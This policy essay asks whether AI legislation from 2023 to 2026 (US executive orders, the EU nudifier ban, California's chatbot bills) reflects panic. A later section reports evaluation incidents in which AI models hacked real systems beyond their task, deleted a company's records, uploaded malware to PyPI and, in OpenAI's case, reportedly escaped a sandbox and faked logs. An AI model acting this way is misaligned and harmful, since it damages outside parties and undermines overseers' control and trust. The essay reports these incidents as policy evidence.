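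Little of the order's text was new, although finishing it on the day of signing makes it seem rushed. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences from the May draft: the shorter window and a consulting role for the commerce secretary. The twelve-day delay gave critics a chance to object, which executive orders rarely allow, but those who used it were mostly officials and technology executives.

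Nobody has published evidence that 30 days is enough time to test a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. According to WIRED's sources, Trump accepted 30 because he thought enough of the industry would agree to it. A voluntary scheme may have needed a limit that companies would accept, but their acceptance isn't evidence that a government laboratory can find a dangerous flaw in that time.

### What the June 2026 order does

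Under order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems, and its director decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though some news reports counted from the later public release. The order also created a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate how they fix software flaws.

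This test fits the danger better than a compute threshold because it depends on what a model can do. Newsom had asked for something similar when he vetoed SB 1047. But the test covers only cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that helps people make biological weapons but is mediocre at hacking. An accident during a developer's own testing, like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, could also happen before the government's review begins.

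Critics disagree about whether the order is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the order overall but feared that officials could use the NSA director's wide discretion against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Both sides could be right, because a careless developer can refuse to take part, while a company that depends on government contracts may feel it has no choice.

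Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Semafor, AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, which left researchers, other companies and US allies guessing, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out.

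The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a hacker could learn from them what it worries about and a developer could train a model to pass them. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the rest of the framework, such as what companies agree to do and how they can dispute a decision.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, raises a related problem. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. She does not question whether Mythos justified the order. She wants federally funded research centres, such as one run by the non-profit MITRE, to assess the tests, and the government's standards agency to publish criteria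 for partners. She accepts that this would take more time and money.

Her criticism is sound, because outsiders found many of the mistakes in SB 1047 and cannot do the same for a classified test. Her remedy would only partly solve the problem, because the research centres don't depend on AI developers for money but already have relationships with the agencies whose work they would be checking.

The evidence mark is therefore partly present. Officials had better evidence of a new danger than Biden's officials had in 2023, but the length of the review was the result of bargaining, and the public cannot examine the test.

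### Haste without fear

In his most recent order on AI, signed on 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence". He had proposed the name at the United Nations about a week earlier and then asked his followers on social media to choose between it and "superior intelligence". About 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order cites no other consultation. The order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged for now, but Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress.

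The order scores badly on speed and evidence, but panic did not drive it. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that technology executives signed a separate accord with him the same day. Enthusiasm, like fear, can produce a hurried order with little evidence behind it. The breadth and fit mark does not apply because the order does not try to reduce any harm.

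### Flaws and elections

The election explains the revocation of Biden's order better than any flaw in the order does. The order may have had serious flaws, but its revocation is poor evidence of them, so the table gives the order no score for later revision.

The change of policy in 2026 is different, because the same president was still in office but the evidence about what AI models could do had changed. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Axios noted that many of the ideas under discussion had been in Biden's order.

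Warner's criticism is partly fair. The June 2026 order came 498 days after the revocation and again involved the government in checking powerful models before their release, which suggests that Trump had repealed the reporting duty without properly considering its purpose. The January 2025 orders therefore score "partly present" for later revision. But the new policy differs from the old one. Biden required companies to report their own test results, while Trump invites them to let officials test the models directly. Biden's duty also might not have given officials an earlier warning about Mythos, since it would have covered the model only if Anthropic had used enough computation to train it.

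## Do AI laws prompted by a particular scandal or death look different?

AI laws that follow a scandal or a death rest on better evidence of harm than the frontier-model laws do, but they are not consistently more hurried or worse drafted. The EU banned AI "nudifier" tools about six months after a scandal over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok. Legislators moved quickly but kept the ban narrow. California legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots in September 2025, after reports linking chatbots to teenagers' suicides. Both bills went through at a normal pace, but one was arguably too weak and the other too broad.

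### The Grok scandal and the EU ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of women and girls without their consent. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics estimated that Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone. A European Commission spokesperson called the material "appalling" and "clearly illegal".

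A few weeks before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that included no such ban. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the members of Parliament in charge of the bill also left a ban out of their first draft. Greens/EFA, the Green group in Parliament, credits the ban to its own amendment, while The Next Web credits a coalition of 57 members. On 11 March 2026, lawmakers reached a deal that included the ban, and the national governments backed a similar deal that week. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, 184 days after AI Forensics began its count.

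Legislators held all the required votes, but they added the ban to a European Union bill they were already rushing to finish by an August deadline, so it missed the consultation and impact assessment with which the Commission normally starts. The preamble to the amending regulation cites no impact assessment for the ban. It describes an "urgent need" for the ban but gives no figures on how many people the banned tools have harmed.

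The wording is much better than this history suggests. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, which an EU directive had already defined. A company may not launch a system designed to make such material, or a general system, such as a chatbot with an image editor, if the company has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people could foreseeably get this material from the system without significant technical changes. An organisation that uses AI breaks the rule only if it sets out to make the banned material.

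The preamble addresses many borderline cases. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish bodies, medical simulations or changing the background of an existing nude picture. Where national law allows it, testers may generate child abuse material to check a system's safeguards, since nobody could otherwise test them lawfully.

Negotiators also seem to have tightened the text. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March that the committee's version would exempt any company with measures restricting such images. The final law requires those measures to be adequate and gives examples, such as filtering a model's output and refusing certain requests.

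The best argument for the ban on AI tools designed to digitally undress people without their consent is that the harm was documented, the victims were identifiable, and the tools' makers could have prevented much of it. The ban also hurts no legitimate users, whereas a pit bull ban hurts owners of gentle dogs.

The Commission had already called the images clearly illegal, but punishing the people who make them does not stop a company from offering the tool. The objection that the ban is symbolic is therefore not very persuasive. A better objection is that legislators left the hardest question open. Nobody has assessed what "reasonable and adequate" safeguards would cost or how well they would work for open-source models, whose developers cannot watch what people do with them. The preamble says only that regulators should consider how a developer releases its system. Yet ComplexDiscovery (2026)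 notes that a company that guesses wrong faces the AI Act's highest level of fines.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators should have rejected the whole Omnibus rather than "presenting limited damage control as victories". A popular ban can make it easier to vote for a bill that delays other protections, though Parliament's final vote was not close.

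The amending regulation set 2 December 2026 as the ban's starting date, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

### Two chatbot bills in California

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. On 30 January 2025, two California senators, Steve Padilla and Josh Becker, introduced SB 243. They told the legislature that the Florida death showed how dangerous the technology could be for children.

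The lawsuit most people now associate with SB 243 came after the Senate had passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 on 3 June 2025. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, had died in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2025) says that the case drew more public attention to the bill. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later. The legislature took 224 days from introduction to final vote, slightly longer than it took over SB 1047, which had no trigger event.

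Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill, AB 1064, passed on the same day as Padilla's SB 243. On 13 October Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

Legislators had several kinds of evidence. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly vote, describes the deaths of Setzer and a Belgian man, and the case of a Texas teenager whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. It also cites a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which the few who used it as a companion reported being lonelier. That finding is ambiguous, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week at work. The analysis attributes such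 behaviour to training that rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users.

This was better evidence of harm than the supporters of SB 1047 had, but it had gaps. Many of the details came from lawsuits that no court had decided. The cases showed that chatbots could respond terribly to a suicidal teenager, but not how often they did, or whether they had caused a death that would not otherwise have happened. None of the evidence showed that the bills' remedies would work.

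SB 243 requires companies to have a published protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who mention suicide to a crisis service. A company must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

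Legislators weakened the bill on 4 September, a week before the final vote, by removing independent audits, exempting some video games and smart speakers, and limiting several duties. Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and called the result "little more than value signaling". James Steyer of Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, said SB 243 was "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

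Steyer was defending a rival bill, but the criticism has some merit. A company has no special duties to a child if it does not know the user is a child, so the law gives companies a reason not to ask. Fortune (2025) also reports that, the month before Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI and Meta had announced changes to how their chatbots respond to distressed teenagers. Still, the law made at least some of these voluntary measures mandatory, including for companies that had not promised any.

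Technology trade groups complained that SB 243 was too broad because it defines a "companion chatbot" as any system that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship. They asked whether a general model that helped someone practise for a job interview would count. The definition probably covers too much, but this matters little because the bill's duties are so light.

### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

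AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating; having sexual conversations; offering therapy without professional supervision; and putting a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy. Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that the last restriction would cause trouble when a seven-year-old asked about Santa.

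Newsom wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. I think he was right about the text, because a developer can make harmful answers rare but can hardly ever show that a chatbot is incapable of giving one. The safest way to comply would have been to exclude everyone under 18, including teenagers who used a chatbot to revise for exams.

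Bauer-Kahan's supporters could point to the 1938 drug law, which made companies prove that a medicine was safe before selling it, though it did not require proof that a drug could never hurt anyone. Supporters could also say that a company that cannot keep its product from encouraging a child's suicide should not offer it to children. That is a strong argument for applying this standard to the worst behaviour on the list, but it does not justify applying it to flattery.

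Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Lobbying may well have influenced Newsom, as it probably did with SB 1047. But he also promised to work on a new bill the following year and signed one.

### Adam's Law

In early 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after other campaigners said legislators should write the rules in the usual way. The legislature then took up many of the measure's ideas in SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, along with a law to keep teenagers off "addictive" social media.

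The new law replaces SB 243's duties to known minors with a much longer set, most of which start in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. They must assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot and submit to independent audits. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The chatbot may not simulate romantic interest in a child or claim to be conscious, and companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent both.

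Several of these changes fix faults that critics found in 2025. The age rule closes the loophole for companies that avoid finding out who their users are, and developers can meet the "reasonable measures" standard, unlike AB 1064's test. Legislators kept making corrections during 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a June version that required companies to alert parents with linked accounts within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk. The final law lets a company connect the child to a crisis line instead, and it does not require an alert if telling the parent could put the child in serious danger.

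The evidence had also improved. The committee cited a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. But legislators rewrote SB 243 without waiting to see how it worked, 332 days after Newsom signed it and before companies had filed any reports on crisis referrals. The time limits are also blunt, because they could apply equally to a child practising French with a general chatbot and one in a romantic role-play. Companies can still avoid most of the new duties by excluding children, the outcome Newsom had warned about.

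A law named after a dead child can be hard to repeal, as the history of Megan's Law shows. The Senate passed its version of Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0. If researchers later find that the time limits have no effect, few politicians will want to argue for removing them.

### What difference does a trigger event make?

| Mark | EU "nudifier" ban | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of drafting | Present | Absent | Absent |
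| Evidentiary basis | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present |
| Breadth and fit | Absent | Partly present | Present |
| Later revision | Too early to score | Partly present | No score: vetoed |

The four marks cannot reliably distinguish these laws from the frontier-model laws. The EU ban looks hurried beside the original AI Act, partly because legislators could add it to the Omnibus, a fast-moving bill. California had no such bill, and its legislative calendar seems to have affected the pace of its bills more than public alarm did. SB 243 and SB 1047 went through the legislature at almost the same pace, although only SB 243 followed a death.

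Supporters of SB 1047 had to rely on forecasts to argue that there would be any harm. After the Grok scandal or Setzer's death, legislators no longer had to predict that AI could hurt people, but they still knew little about which rules would help. The evidence mark is therefore only partly present for the EU ban and the two California bills. A vivid case can hide the lack of evidence about remedies, because people who are certain about the harm may feel less need to ask what would prevent it.

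A trigger event does not determine how well legislators write a law, either. The two California bills came from the same legislature in the same session and followed largely the same deaths, yet SB 243 required too little of companies and AB 1064 required something close to impossible. The EU ban scored best on fit because its drafters could describe the harmful act precisely. An intimate image made without consent is much easier to define than an unhealthy friendship with a chatbot. The breed ban in the Dangerous Dogs Act fit poorly because Parliament tried to prevent attacks by defining what a dangerous dog looked like.

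Three texts are too few to support a general rule, and the two California bills are hardly independent of each other. All three also respond to prominent cases of sexual abuse or children's deaths, where sympathy for the victims is especially strong and few politicians want to vote no. A scandal over biased hiring software might lead to legislation more slowly, or to none.

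## Is it panic to legislate before harm is proven?

Legislating before anyone has proved harm is not in itself a sign of panic. Panic can also follow proven harm, as it did with the Dangerous Dogs Act and Megan's Law, which were both passed after attacks that nobody disputed. How much proof a law needs depends mainly on what it makes people do. A duty to report what a company knows about its models needs much less proof than a ban on releasing them.

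Many critics of AI laws reason roughly like this:

1. Nobody has shown that AI causes the harm the law is meant to prevent.
2. Legislators who act without such proof are acting on fear.
3. Laws made in fear are usually bad and are hard to get rid of.
4. Legislators should therefore wait until someone proves the harm or the fear passes.

Critics are right that AI had not caused any of the catastrophes described in the frontier-model laws when legislators wrote them. But legislators who act before harm is proven may be relying on a forecast, so it is a mistake to assume they are acting out of fear. If the forecast is badly supported, the law rests on weak evidence, but that does not show that anyone was frightened.

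### The case for waiting

Grady and Castro made the most direct case for waiting in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a May 2023 paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They describe a four-stage "tech panic cycle". At first, only specialists know about a new technology, and few people fear it. Alarm rises as campaigners, journalists and threatened industries exaggerate the danger, then falls as people start using the technology. Finally, everyone moves on. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the rising stage and advised legislators to pause any new law aimed at it until the final stage.

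Their examples are mostly fair. American newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and a physician at Heidelberg linked it to tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, Britain's home secretary, said in 1916 that films were responsible for much of the recent rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as home secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema probably prevented more crime than it caused.

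But books, records and films are a selective sample. People also feared exploding steamboats and untested medicines, and they were right to. The cycle doesn't account for fears that turn out to be justified. If a danger is real, the public may never move on, and then the pause would never end.

If a new alarm resembles an old false one, that is also only weak evidence that the new one is false. Grady and Castro criticised a newspaper for implying that a chatbot had contributed to a man's suicide, and compared the report to nineteenth-century claims about novels. By 2025 several families were suing chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. A lawsuit does not prove that a chatbot caused a death, but the possibility deserved a more serious response than a comparison with novels. Grady and Castro had a stronger argument about the EU AI Act, where they noticed that members of Parliament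 were adding rules for generative AI that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered.

In *Beware of panic policies*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, takes his main example of a panic policy from November 2001, when Americans were especially nervous about flying. The American Academy of Pediatrics proposed that children under two have their own seats and belts on aircraft instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed lap seating because some parents would drive if they had to buy another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous.

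A group of paediatricians calculated the plan's cost using assumptions that favoured it. Even if no family switched to driving and each child's round trip cost only $20 more, the plan would cost about $4.3 million for each year of life saved, with future years counted for less than present ones. That is about 215,000 round trips to save one year of life. The agency rejected the plan.

This is a very good argument for calculating what a rule would achieve, but not for waiting until harm occurs, because people already knew that infants died in plane crashes. The missing evidence was about the remedy, as it was for California's chatbot bills. Frazier accepts that AI tools have had tragic outcomes for several young Americans, but he objects to hasty bans that might keep children from useful tools when psychiatrists are scarce.

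Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, objects to most laws written for a particular technology. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he finds the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation in the history of printing, elevators and AI, and uses Cohen's work on moral panics to help explain it. He would rather rely on the common law, the general rules on matters such as negligence and defamation that judges have developed case by case. A court can decide whether a company took reasonable care without defining a frontier model. Dickinson also expects large companies to influence detailed rules and small ones to struggle with them. For example, the social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify their users' ages. He would still allow legal changes that are "rare, modest, and general".

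In *AI rules cannot mimic the chaos*, Dom Hallas, who runs a British lobby group called the Startup Coalition, compares the Dangerous Dogs Act with the Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful content on the internet, rather than with AI legislation. He argues that AI legislation should not follow the same path as the Online Safety Act. That act took at least five years, so haste was not the problem. Hallas complains that campaigners wanted the bill to cover everything from ticket touting to edited photographs, that politicians promised more than a law could deliver, and that governments underfund enforcers. These are good warnings about breadth and fit, but they apply equally to laws against proven harms.

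### Rules that gather evidence

By 2024 politicians, investors and academics were calling for "evidence-based AI policy". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, for example, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell give the best reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that legislators who demand strong evidence before passing any law may block the laws that would produce that evidence.

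Companies hold much of the evidence of harm from AI and often have reasons not to share it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's e-mail about a possible design fault could later help someone suing the company.

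Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by asking for more research. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and they invite readers to tell his words apart from a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047. The comparison proves little about whether asking for evidence on AI is a delaying tactic or a reasonable request, because researchers had already linked smoking to a great many deaths by 1965, while nobody had linked an AI model to a catastrophe by 2024.

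Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packaging is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these can improve that understanding.

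They list fifteen goals for rules of this kind, including registering large models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully met nine of these goals and the United States only one, by having an AI safety institute. California's SB 53 has since adopted versions of several of them.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, asked for a high standard of evidence when legislators pursue "highly committal policy". A duty to report incidents hardly fits that description. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they do not make its argument wrong.

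Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of making companies register their largest models "practically negligible", which is plausible because so few companies would have to register. But the EU's requirement to train staff who used AI was also a process rule, and it was burdensome because it covered nearly everyone. It also gave regulators very little information. A process rule is easy to justify on thin evidence only if it produces useful information and applies to few people.

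Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that audits and disclosures create only the appearance of oversight if the government has no experts to evaluate them. They point to the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies must prepare, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although the government knows little about their benefits. This is a stronger objection to SB 53 than the claim that panic produced it. The law was also supposed to gather evidence, but legislators made the state's best source of information, the duty to report incidents, apply in most cases only after serious harm has occurred.

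Some bills both require disclosure and restrict conduct. SB 1047 would have made developers publish their safety plans and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The release rule needed better evidence to justify it than the publication rule did, so a critic could reasonably have supported only the publication rule.

### The cost of being wrong

| Choice | If the danger turns out to be small | If the danger turns out to be real |
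|---|---|---|
| Pass no law | Little is lost | People may suffer harm that a law could have prevented |
| Require information | Companies and regulators waste some time and money | Officials may get a warning, but still have to act on it |
| Restrict the technology | People lose useful products, and the rule may be hard to repeal | The rule prevents harm, if it fits the danger |

A restriction needs more proof of harm than a reporting rule because it costs more. Suppose a reporting rule costs $5 million a year and a restriction costs $250 million. To cover its cost, the reporting rule would have to lower the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, while the restriction would have to lower it by fifty.

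Nobody knows how large the risk from human-level AI is. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of it are not meaningful, since there are no past cases to calibrate them against. The lack of past cases is a good reason not to base a severe restriction on someone's estimate, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that the risk is close to zero.

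Both sides fear a mistake that can't be undone. Supporters of early laws fear a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier fear a bad statute, because businesses adapt to it and then have reasons to defend it, much as Logan found with the sex offender registries. Dickinson and Frazier think legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by acting too late. One of their examples is California's flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health people understood only later.

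If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want them to use sunset clauses, "sunrise" clauses that delay a law until regulators are ready to enforce it, and a required review of whether the law worked. The European Commission's rejected plan to tie the start of the high-risk rules to technical standards was a kind of sunrise clause.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, shows that even a restriction can work this way. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that governments adopted it in 1987 while the science was still developing. Expert panels then reviewed the evidence regularly, and governments amended the treaty for decades. Governments weren't acting purely on a forecast, because scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. But scientists were still arguing about its cause when governments restricted the suspected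 chemicals.

If legislators do nothing until a disaster proves the danger, they will write the law just after it, when the public is most frightened and doubters are most likely to keep quiet. Anyone who worries about panic therefore has a good reason to want the law drafted earlier.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

Legislators now have evidence that did not exist when they wrote the AI laws. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests for similar cases. It reported three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth and published a fuller assessment of the first three.

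All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because someone had misconfigured the test environment. The instructions also did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

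- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
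- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). It changed its mind in September, deciding that it had relied too much on the models' frequent statements that the internet was simulated. It concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

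Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond the task or hidden what they did. The company was judging its own products, but it also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given it internet access on purpose.

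### Which forecasts the incidents support

| Forecast | What Anthropic's four incidents show |
|---|---|
| AI models will break into real systems without a person directing each step | They did |
| Testing before release will miss some dangerous behaviour | Anthropic's testing gave no warning that the problem was this severe |
| AI will cause mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars of damage | Anthropic reported nothing close to this |
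| AI will copy itself to escape human control | Anthropic found no case of it in the three incidents it first reported |
| AI will pursue its own goals against people's wishes | The models kept to the tasks they had been given |
| AI will help people make biological weapons | The incidents have no bearing on this |

The Hugging Face attack supports a slightly stronger conclusion than Anthropic's cases do. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Anthropic's models did not conceal what they did, but OpenAI's agents reportedly faked activity logs, so we can't assume a lack of concealment across all developers.

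None of this makes extinction or mass casualties likely. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and a properly isolated test would have prevented all four incidents. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" AI after the Hugging Face attack drew attention away from OpenAI's security failures. Their complaint is fair, but a company's carelessness doesn't rule out bad behavior by its model. When one industry group opposed SB 1047, it dismissed the idea of AI breaking into computers on its own as science fiction. The incidents make that position much harder to defend.

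The incidents also reveal a weakness in Dickinson's preference for the common law, because a court can help only if somebody knows they have a reason to sue. Anthropic found the incidents it reported in July by looking for them. It managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Dickinson could reply that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI mainly under older, general laws. But that case also followed a company's disclosure, so it supports having both general laws and a duty to report.

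The evidence mark concerns what legislators knew when they wrote a law, so evidence from 2026 cannot improve the scores of earlier laws. For the same reason, a few quiet years would not have shown that those legislators had panicked. The incidents matter more for new bills, because legislators who ignore them will be ignoring evidence.

### When companies raise the alarm

In a November 2026 paper, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI is an inverted moral panic. Many of the loudest warnings come from the heads, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build AI, rather than from outsiders like Cohen's editors and bishops. Luccioni and LaCroix describe these warnings as a form of marketing, since a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. They also think the warnings distract people from present harms, such as pollution from data centres, and could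 lead to licensing rules and compute thresholds that protect large companies from smaller rivals.

Company leaders have raised the alarm about AI, but so have Bengio and other researchers outside the companies. It is harder to accept that the leaders did so to get rules that protected them, because OpenAI and Meta each opposed at least one of the frontier-model bills, and Anthropic gave SB 1047 only cautious support. The laws that passed also spare small developers most of the duties. Companies could still benefit from future rules, so OpenAI's recent call for a stronger SB 53 deserves scrutiny.

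Calling the alarm a panic also assumes that it is out of proportion to the danger, which is what is in dispute. How legislators responded to the warnings matters more for judging a law. A company's leaders know things about their models that outsiders do not, but they also have products to sell and rivals to hold back. Their warnings, and their assurances that a product is safe, should therefore count for less than test results that someone else can check.

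Luccioni and LaCroix take a position close to Dickinson's, although they distrust large technology companies and he distrusts legislators. Like him, they would first apply existing law, such as negligence and consumer protection law. They are more willing than he is to add new laws, but they want each one to target a particular use of AI because they think "AI" is too vague a term to regulate. That objection is reasonable for a law covering all AI, but much less so for the frontier-model laws, which define the models they cover by computation and the developers by revenue.
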